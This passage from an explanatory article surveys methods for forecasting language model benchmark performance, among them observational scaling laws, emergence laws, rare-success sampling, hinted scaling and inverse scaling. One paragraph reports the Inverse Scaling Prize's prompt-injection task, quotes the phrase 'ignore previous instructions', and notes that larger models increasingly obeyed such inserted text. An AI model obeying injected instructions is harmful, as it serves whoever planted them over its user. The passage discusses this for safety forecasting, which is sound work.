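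X = 1.62 × MMLU + 1.95 × ARC Challenge + 0.55 × HellaSwag − 0.63 × Winogrande + 0.14 × TruthfulQA + 6.80 × XWinograd + 6.52 × HumanEval − 8.00

The predicted accuracy is 1 / (1 + exp(−X)). GSM8K was left out because a test of school mathematics would have made the prediction too easy. XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, has the largest weight, although it has no obvious connection with multiplication. The weights reflect which scores happened to rise together in these 21 families, so a developer who trained a model to resolve pronouns better should not expect its arithmetic to improve.

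### A model that does not exist yet

The formula requires the target model's benchmark scores, which nobody can measure before the model is trained. For a planned model, the forecaster has to estimate capability scores from its planned compute, using the line that relates compute to capability in its model family. The forecast then depends on the new model using compute as efficiently as the other models in its family.

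The first Llama models from Meta show how much this step can matter. The table applies the multiplication formula to their measured benchmark scores:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | X | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.0 × 10²² | −0.85 | 30% |
| Llama 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | −0.11 | 47% |
| Llama 30B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.08 | 75% |

Suppose Meta had not yet trained the 65B model. A straight line through the three smaller models gives X = 1.38 at its compute, which means a predicted accuracy of 80% instead of the 75% predicted from its actual benchmark scores, even though the 65B model used only twice as much compute as the 30B. A line through only the 7B and 13B models gives a prediction of 89%. All three percentages are predicted multiplication scores, not measured ones. The differences between them come entirely from replacing the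 65B model's benchmark scores with its family's line, and any error in the sigmoid would be additional.

A developer therefore needs several models of different sizes from the new family, trained with the planned recipe and a known amount of compute, and tested on the same benchmarks as the published models. A developer's first model has no others in its family to fit a line to, but proxy runs can fill that role. The proxy models need measurable capability scores, but they don't need to be good at the target task. Even small models can meet this requirement, because the first component changes smoothly over about five orders of magnitude of compute, including sizes at which MMLU and GSM8K scores are still at chance.

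Some tasks depend on the components that compute predicts less well. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the third component has a weight of 39.55 and the first only 5.98. The third varies less between models, but its weight is so much larger that it still affects the forecast a lot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the component analysis on newer benchmarks and post-trained models. Three components again explained about 95% of the variation, but as compute increased, the best results rose clearly only on the first component and stayed almost flat on the other two. Forecasts of subtraction performance based on compute could therefore be much worse than those based on measured benchmark scores.

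Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws cannot be applied directly to planning a pretraining run. Two months after releasing the paper, they revised it to clarify that its predictions were based on benchmark scores rather than training compute.

### Results on held-out models

In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent (unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication). With dozens of models on the plot instead of five or so, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The weaker models' scores were often enough to locate where the curve rises, even when they were only slightly above chance.

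On the two arithmetic tasks, the usual compute limit would have put many models with nearly perfect scores in the fitting set, so the researchers lowered the limit to a quarter of its usual value. The method was less successful on a task that involved converting text to phonetic symbols. It predicted that performance would rise but not exactly how, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

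Capability scores predicted the held-out results with a much lower mean squared error than training compute or model size did. This advantage did not depend much on the cutoff between weak and strong models. The researchers tried several cutoffs in each of eight versions of the emergent-task test, and capability scores had a much lower overall error in seven of the versions.

However, the capability forecast used measured benchmark results from the model it was predicting, while the compute forecast used a single number that a developer knows before training. The tests are good evidence that a finished model's results on ordinary benchmarks predict its results on unusual ones, which helps someone who wants to avoid an expensive test. They are weaker evidence about models that nobody has trained.

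Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas extrapolated well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for GSM8K with plain prompting, though still more accurate than predictions from compute. This was a strong test because the formulas were fixed in advance and couldn't be adjusted to fit the new results. But it had the same limitation, since the researchers had to measure the new models' benchmark scores before predicting anything.

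The researchers also tried the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. The developers of proprietary models had not disclosed their compute, so the researchers held out the top 10% of models by score rather than by compute. Forecasts based only on models with much lower scores were close for GPT-4 on both tests and for Claude 2 on AgentBench. But the study included just 27 instruction-tuned models, so each test set had at most three. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

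A forecaster can also predict how much a prompting technique will help larger models by fitting separate curves to results with and without it. Ruan and colleagues did this for *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. At the compute of Llama 2 7B, their formulas give a GSM8K accuracy of 6% without the technique and 17% with it. At the compute of Llama 2 70B, which is ten times as much, accuracy rises from 17% to 61%, so someone who tested the technique only on small models would greatly underestimate how much it helps larger ones. Sampling five chains of reasoning and combining their answers adds only about 1 percentage point at the smaller size and 5 at the larger.

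Forecasting performance on a new task doesn't require testing every published model, which would be expensive. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with 12 models, chosen by family to cover a wide range of capabilities, as with all 47. Choosing models at random worked much worse, even with 20.

The method does not correct for *contamination*, which occurs when benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. Contamination inflates the model's capability scores, so forecasts of its performance on other tasks will probably be too high.

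### Filling gaps in a table

Some studies report very accurate predictions because they fill gaps in a table of known results. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They hid some results at random and trained a small neural network on the rest, giving it each model's family and size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network predicted the hidden results with a typical error of less than 5 points and explained over 95% of their variation.

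When results are hidden at random, the network may only have to predict a model's score on a task with two examples in the prompt, given its scores with one and three. Ye and colleagues made the test harder by hiding all results of certain model families on certain tasks. The share of variation explained fell to 86%, even though the network could still learn from those families' results on other tasks and from other families' results on the same tasks. Its predictions were less accurate for larger models, and it sometimes predicted sudden improvements that never happened. Ye and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly interpolation, meaning prediction within the range of the known data.

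*Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) applies a technique that websites use to recommend films. Such a site estimates how a user would rate a film from that user's other ratings and the ratings of similar users. In the paper, models take the place of users, and tasks that of films. The program gives each model and each task a short list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until combining a model's list with a task's list reproduces the known scores.

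One study used a table of published scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, with 56% of the cells filled. The simplest version of its prediction method had an average error of 9.5 points on scores withheld from it. A neural network that also received details such as model size and the skill tested by each task had an average error of 7.9 points. Some of this error comes from inconsistency in the published scores, which can differ by up to about 10 points for the same model on the same task, depending on the prompt and other test settings.

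Zhang and colleagues also predicted the scores of larger models, such as Llama 2 70B. When the program had no results for the target model, its squared error was higher than that of an ordinary scaling law. When it had the model's results on just two tasks, its error was lower than the scaling law's. A forecaster planning a training run has no results for the target model, which is the case where the scaling law did better.

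Gap-filling can still reduce the forecaster's other work by showing which benchmarks are worth running. Ye and colleagues searched for small sets of tasks that best predicted a new model family's results on the other tasks. A set of eight did as well as BIG-Bench Hard, a popular selection of 24. A forecaster with many published models to test could avoid most of the testing this way.

### The best score that a compute budget can buy

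*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates a score near the top of the range that post-trained models reach at each pretraining budget. It uses data on about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, including roughly 2,000 that the researchers tested themselves.

For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve of score against the logarithm of compute, with about 98% of models expected to fall below it (the 0.98 *quantile*). The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up towards the best results.

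Tracking only the best model at each level of compute would be simpler but less reliable. The top score tends to rise as people release more models, even if their methods don't improve, and one suspicious result can determine it. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

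The curves give these values for a pretraining budget of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98% of models score below |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Hard reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

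To find out whether such curves stay valid, the researchers divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models from each of the first three periods and checked it against those from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MUSR and GPQA, the share of new models below the curve was always within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That is a lenient test. Out of 500 new models, 10 should score above the curve, and an error of up to 2 points allows any number from 0 to 20. The test also ignores how far above the curve those models score. In a stricter version that checked different levels of compute separately and averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's coverage was off by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. On the penalty used for fitting, which counts distance, the sigmoid did about 21% better than the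 flat line.

The curve for mathematics kept rising. More new models than intended beat the old curve on MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, especially between the first two periods. Models released after March 2025 beat it again on MATH, mostly at the high end of the compute range, while the curves for the other benchmarks mostly held. In a separate fit by model size and date, the estimated 98% level for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 54% in the table is far too low a target for a new model.

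The gap between base models and the curve also depends on the task. Base models are close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, where post-training brings the largest gains. A forecast of the base model's score is therefore a reasonable guide to the finished model's score on exam questions, but not on mathematics or instruction-following.

The researchers compared each curve with new models only where the two periods' compute ranges overlapped, so the results show how well a curve holds over time, not whether it extends to larger compute budgets. To predict the performance of a run bigger than any in the data, a forecaster has to assume that the fitted sigmoid still holds at that scale. The researchers also fitted curves to a smaller set of frontier models, including closed ones. Scores on a difficult subset of GPQA clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level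 5 and a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier showed no such pattern.

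## Predicting abilities that small models do not show

The methods described so far need at least one model that scores above chance on the target task, either one of the forecaster's own proxy runs or a model from another developer's family. If every available model scores at chance, the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. For example, if five proxy runs all score between 24% and 26% on a four-option test, those scores are as compatible with a target run that reaches 60% as with one that stays at 25%.

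A smoother metric sometimes reveals a trend, but on some tasks, including MMLU, scores still stay flat across small models. The forecaster then has to change the models or the test. Researchers have fine-tuned small models on the task, sampled thousands of attempts at each problem, and given the models part of the solution.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their benchmark scores with their pretraining loss. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at chance until their loss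 fell to about 2.2.

A forecaster who knows the threshold can turn it into a model size. If the amount of data is fixed and loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the irreducible loss, then loss reaches a threshold η at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The researchers found the loss threshold of 2.2 by training models on both sides of it. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All of these stayed close to chance on the four tasks. Someone with only those 28 models could have concluded that any threshold lay below the losses the models had reached, but not how far below. The researchers conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict such abilities.

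A forecaster also cannot simply reuse another developer's loss threshold, because a loss of 2.2 may correspond to a very different level of ability if the tokeniser or training text is different.

### The emergence law

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) based a forecasting method on fine-tuning small models on the task to be predicted. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of training of the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models' scores still stayed flat at first and then rose, but the rise began at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models, than without fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, it began in even weaker models.

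Researchers normally test a base model with a *few-shot prompt*, which contains a handful of worked examples, and do no fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of fine-tuning on very little data. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, they describe the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which it begins, which they call the *point of emergence*. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

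E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

This is the *emergence law*. E can't be observed directly, so the researchers substitute the law into the first formula and jointly fit all five constants (A, B, k, α and C) to the fine-tuned models' scores. They give the most weight to results from the smallest amounts of fine-tuning data, which are closest to the few-shot case they want to predict. To forecast few-shot performance, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which is five for MMLU.

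An invented example shows how far this last step reaches. The two laws below are almost the same wherever there are measurements:

| Fine-tuning examples | E with α = 2 | E with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (measured) | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| 250 (measured) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 5 (forecast for the prompt) | 1.83 | 1.96 |

A difference of 0.03 nats in the middle of the data becomes 0.13 nats in the forecast. To estimate this kind of uncertainty, Snell and colleagues use *posterior sampling*. They draw 100,000 sets of constants, with better-fitting sets more likely to be drawn, calculate the point of emergence for each, and take the middle 90% of the results as an interval.

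### Hits and misses

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which all scored at or near chance when prompted. They then used the larger models to find where scores really started to rise. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, they used CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. All values except those in the last column are pretraining losses in nats:

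| Task | Predicted point | 90% interval | Actual point | Furthest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The actual thresholds for GSM8K and MMLU differ by 0.17 nats, although the two tasks shared a threshold in the English and Chinese models. A threshold found on one task therefore does not reliably predict the threshold on another, even within one model family.

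Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats, and all four of their predictions did. That standard is fairly loose, since the 13- and 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 models differ by 0.1 nats, according to the losses they read from Meta's plots, and the larger model took 2.6 times as much compute to train.

The 90% intervals contain the actual point on only two of the four tasks. On MMLU the rise came after the interval, and on CoLA it came before, which is more worrying for a safety team. Four tasks are too few to measure calibration, but these intervals look too narrow. Their width also depends on a temperature setting that Snell and colleagues had to adjust because the sampling was otherwise unstable.

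To test how far ahead the method can predict, they removed the most trained checkpoints one at a time and refitted. The last column compares the compute of the best checkpoint in the earliest successful fit with that of the first model past the point of emergence. On MMLU, the method still worked with two checkpoints removed, but removing a third raised the error to 0.66 nats. On CommonsenseQA, removing one raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The 3.9-times lead on GSM8K is a generous estimate, because the method narrowly failed with three checkpoints removed but succeeded with four removed. Stopping at the first failure would reduce the lead to about 1.3 times.

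The prediction error also depended on which fine-tuning examples were used. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only one set of samples gave an error of 0.035 nats, while using only the other gave 1.557. They also compared formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks they used to judge accuracy, so the chosen formula may do somewhat worse on new tasks.

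The law estimates the point at which the score will rise above chance, not the score itself. The straight line after that point serves only to locate it.

### Using the law on pretraining data and harder code

In one case study, Snell and colleagues asked which of two pretraining datasets would make a model's MMLU ability emerge sooner. The first and second versions of OpenLLaMA were trained on different data, so the researchers measured the loss of both on the same web text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss of 2.254 for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The actual values were 2.226 and 2.318, so they predicted the order correctly.

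They interpret the earlier rise as a sign that the second dataset is better. A developer with a fixed budget would also need to know how much compute each dataset takes to reach those losses. Loss on web text is also an imperfect measure for this comparison, because the two versions differ in both training text and tokeniser.

The other case study was a real forecast on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning all three on varying amounts of APPS data, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. A scaling law fitted to the Llama 2 models converts this loss to roughly 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval, from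 225 to 830 billion.

At the same 2 trillion training tokens, a 325-billion-parameter model would take 4.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same data. Later models that solve APPS problems do not settle whether the forecast was right, because they were trained on different data.

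It is still unclear why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. On MMLU, the point hardly moved with worked examples in the prompt or with *prefix tuning*, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But a very restricted form of fine-tuning that changes the parameters moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up its development. They suspect that it will help less on tasks that combine many skills.

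### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure very low success rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers to a problem until a set number r of them pass an automatic check, and the estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. In practice r is 1 or 2, and the program stops after about 100,000 attempts even if fewer than r answers have passed.

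Easy problems finish quickly, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. In the worst case, testing one model on HumanEval's 164 problems could take 16 million answers.

Stopping at a success also pushes the estimate upwards. If the true rate is 1%, the average of r/K over many repetitions is about 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2. When r is at least 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias. A forecaster who wants an ordinary success rate should use it, especially when comparing rare successes in small models with frequent ones in large models.

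Hu and colleagues then fit the formula

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

which is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score, with model size in place of compute. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the largest. They tried fitting it to the average over all problems and to each problem separately. For problems that small models almost never solved, the separate fits also used the loss on the correct answer. Besides HumanEval, the tests were two BIG-Bench tasks, Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emoji describes.

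| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05%, relative to the actual rate, comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, the same method's prediction was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short, because each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the target therefore took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest proxy run. The target still failed most of the time, so the results don't show that the formula holds once performance rises steeply.

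Hu and colleagues found tasks where the formula probably does not hold. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

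The number of steps in a task would not explain this acceleration, because if the success rate on each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the whole task and growth slows. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a problem. One works better in small models, while another improves faster with size and eventually takes over. Even perfectly accurate measurements from small models would then describe the first mechanism. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it has more constants, and the researchers call their test of the idea superficial.

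### Giving part of the solution

Another option is to make the problems easier by a controlled amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues define a hint level H, with H = 0 as the original benchmark. They tried three types of hint:

- *Truncation* puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with a share of its words hidden.
- *Logit mixing* adds a stronger teacher model's scores for each possible next token to those of the model under test.

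With half the words hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. Hints also acted much like extra compute, so the researchers fitted one formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃))

C is compute, σ is the sigmoid function, B and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the performance floor for small models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6. A hint level H of 0.75 then adds 4.5 inside the sigmoid, as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. A 10²⁰ FLOP model with that hint should do about as well as a 10²³ FLOP model without one. The forecaster fits the constants to small models' results at many hint levels, then enters the target model's compute and sets H to zero.

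Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing and models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the 10²³ FLOP Delphi model's score on GSM8K, and came within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point. Across nine versions of the experiment with different sets of small models, the forecasts with hints were off by 3.3 points on average. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the largest small model had 0.03% of the target model's compute.

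Masking and truncation don't need a teacher, but each was less reliable on its own. In extrapolations of more than tenfold on Delphi, masking's forecasts were too low and truncation's were too high. Averaging the two worked well, but their errors may not cancel on a new task. Truncation also did little for weak models, as those below 10²² FLOP got at most 12% right even when given the full solution except the final answer.

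The researchers also tested this average on finished Qwen and Gemma models, using competition mathematics problems (AIME) and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Counting the Delphi tests, it beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 tests. Across all model families and benchmarks, the median error of hinted forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the sigmoid. In the most extreme case, the sigmoid predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

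The comparison probably overstates the benefit of hints, because few forecasters would trust a sigmoid fitted to two scores near zero. The 19 tests also overlap, since many reuse a model family with one more model added. The main tests left out families in which every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about how often the method would predict an improvement that never comes.

A hint is useful only if it leaves the model part of the problem to solve. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models credit for the correct answer on a random share H of attempts. A model with true accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H)a. Every model with zero accuracy therefore scores H, so the easier test adds no information about which of them is closer to succeeding.

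### Variation between training runs

These methods rely on signs of an ability in the small models, but two models of the same size may differ by chance. The *seed* is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and often the order of the data. In the small networks described earlier, changing only the seed sometimes changed whether a network learned a task.

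When only some training runs acquire an ability, a forecaster with few proxy runs can easily miss it. If 20% of runs at some size acquire it, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and three runs will all miss it 51% of the time. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%. The average score can also mislead. If 60% of runs at the target model's size would score 40% and the rest would score 2%, the average would be about 25%, but no run would score near that.

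Some evidence from larger models suggests that extra seeds help. The original Delphi suite had one run at most compute budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained two more runs at each of the seven smallest budgets and three runs at each of two new budgets, then averaged the scores at each budget. Their logit-mixing forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average with the added runs, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seeds. Part of the improvement may come from the new budgets.

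This does not show that GSM8K ability appears by chance in some Delphi runs and not in others, because averaging would help just as much if the scores had ordinary random noise. The 10²³ FLOP model was also trained only once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs.

### What each method needs

The right method depends largely on what materials exist for the task:

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Tested extrapolation in compute |
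|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples and checkpoints of varying ability | The loss at which scores start to rise | Up to 4.3 times |
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | An automatic checker and a chance level near zero | The success rate | About 2.6 times |
| Partial solutions (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Correct solutions, and a teacher model for logit mixing | The accuracy | 1,000 times, with an error under 3 points |

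Partial solutions have produced the best result so far, but the thousandfold extrapolation comes from one benchmark and one target model. Logit mixing also needs a teacher model that is better at the task and, in the tested version, uses the same tokeniser. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the correct solution in its prompt. Forecasts were poor with teachers from within the Qwen and Gemma families.

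Correct solutions are hardest to get for the abilities a developer most wants to predict. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had stronger models write the solutions, and kept only exam questions those models could solve correctly. A developer whose next model will be the strongest in the world would need people to write them. The same goes for fine-tuning data, although it does not have to cover the test problems. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured performance on a separate validation set.

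Repeated sampling avoids this if a program can check the answers, as it can for code. It does not work on multiple-choice tests, where extra attempts by a model that is guessing only give a more precise estimate of its chance of guessing correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried repeated attempts as a type of hint, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This generally improved on the ordinary sigmoid but did worse than showing partial solutions.

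Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that its developers have tested on multiple-choice questions. It requires many short training runs. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints on thirteen datasets each, for a total of 78 runs. An estimate of where the ability begins may be enough to decide when to start preparing safeguards, but a developer who needs to know whether the target model will score 30% or 60% still needs another method to predict how the score rises from there.

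## Tasks on which scores fall, reverse or follow no trend

A curve can fit the scores of every proxy run and still be wrong about whether a larger model will score higher or lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests four proxy models on questions with two options each. The model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP scores 50%, the chance level, and those trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP score 45%, 40% and 35%. A straight line fits these scores perfectly when they are plotted against the logarithm of compute, and it forecasts 25% for a target run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the target run scores 88%.

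Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when scores fall as models grow, and *U-shaped scaling* when scores fall and then rise. The power laws and sigmoids in the earlier sections can fit scores that only rise or only fall, but not scores that change direction. On some other tasks, scores follow no clear trend, so forecasters cannot extrapolate them.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, the scores of several GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch tasks whose results came only from a quirk of GPT-3. Training compute for the models in the contest ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP.

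The contest received 99 submissions, and 11 of them won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. Many entries showed inverse scaling but did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in real use.

A wrong answer key would also produce falling scores, because better models would disagree with it more often. The organisers therefore paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the key at least 98% of the time.

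McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- *Repeating memorised text.* One task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to prefer the familiar ending, "fonder".
- *Imitating flaws in the training data.* Modus Tollens gives the model two statements: if John has a pet, he has a dog, and John doesn't have a dog. It then asks whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong, and larger models may learn the mistake from their writing.
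- *Solving an easier task instead.* NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Larger models tend to answer the question as if the "not" were missing.
- *Following misleading examples.* The worked examples in the prompt have correct answers, but a simpler, wrong rule would give the same answers.

These causes are the researchers' interpretation, and some of the results have other possible explanations. In Modus Tollens, for instance, small models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%. But the correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a small model could score 100% by always answering "Yes", without using any logic.

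### One item from Hindsight Neglect

In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten worked examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the answer is "no". In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250. He plays and wins, and the answer is "yes".

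Both answers are correct, because Michael's bet loses $818.55 on average and David's gains $173.50. But in all ten examples the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could get every example right just by checking whether the player won money.

In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the correct answer is "no", but the shortcut gives "yes". A model that cannot use either rule guesses and scores about 50%, while one that has learned the shortcut scores much lower.

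Scores in the contest started near chance and dropped below it at around 10²² FLOP. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5. OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend and scored 100%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier models would have predicted a very low score.

McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models. OpenAI disclosed so little about GPT-4's training that outsiders can't tell how much of the reversal came from scale and how much from other changes.

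### Running the tasks on a larger model

Google's PaLM models provide a cleaner test because they belong to one family. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 winning tasks. The largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 4.5 times as much as the most heavily trained model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks and rose throughout on one. The other four tasks still showed inverse scaling.

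Some of these upturns were small. On Memo Trap and NeQA, the 540-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 62-billion one but still worse than the smallest model. GPT-4 also did badly on Memo Trap, scoring below chance and below every GPT-3 model, although it did well on Modus Tollens. More scale therefore doesn't reliably reverse a fall in scores.

To explain the turns, Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a *distractor task*, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real one. They did not test this explanation, but simple arithmetic shows that it could produce the scores in the opening example. Suppose a model falls for the distractor on a share d of the questions, solves the real task on a share t, and guesses on the rest.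 With two options, its accuracy is 0.5 + (t − d)/2:

| Compute (FLOP) | Falls for the distractor | Solves the real task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (proxy run) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ (proxy run) | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| 10²¹ (proxy run) | 22% | 2% | 40% |
| 10²² (proxy run) | 34% | 4% | 35% |
| 10²³ | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 10²⁴ (target run) | 10% | 86% | 88% |

The four proxy runs mostly measure how quickly models learn the distractor, and contain very little information about the ability that determines the target's score.

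Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence, even if that sentence is an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions". Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, probably because they were learning to copy the pattern. Beyond that, they got worse in every series as they began to follow the inserted instruction. A safety team whose proxy runs stopped at 10²¹ FLOP would have forecast that larger models would resist such attacks better.

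The direction of a trend can also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompts for the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling, the trend became U-shaped on three and flat on one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made scores rise steadily with scale on four tasks, including NeQA. A forecast based on one prompt may therefore be wrong for the same model tested with another.

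### Opposite trends that cancel

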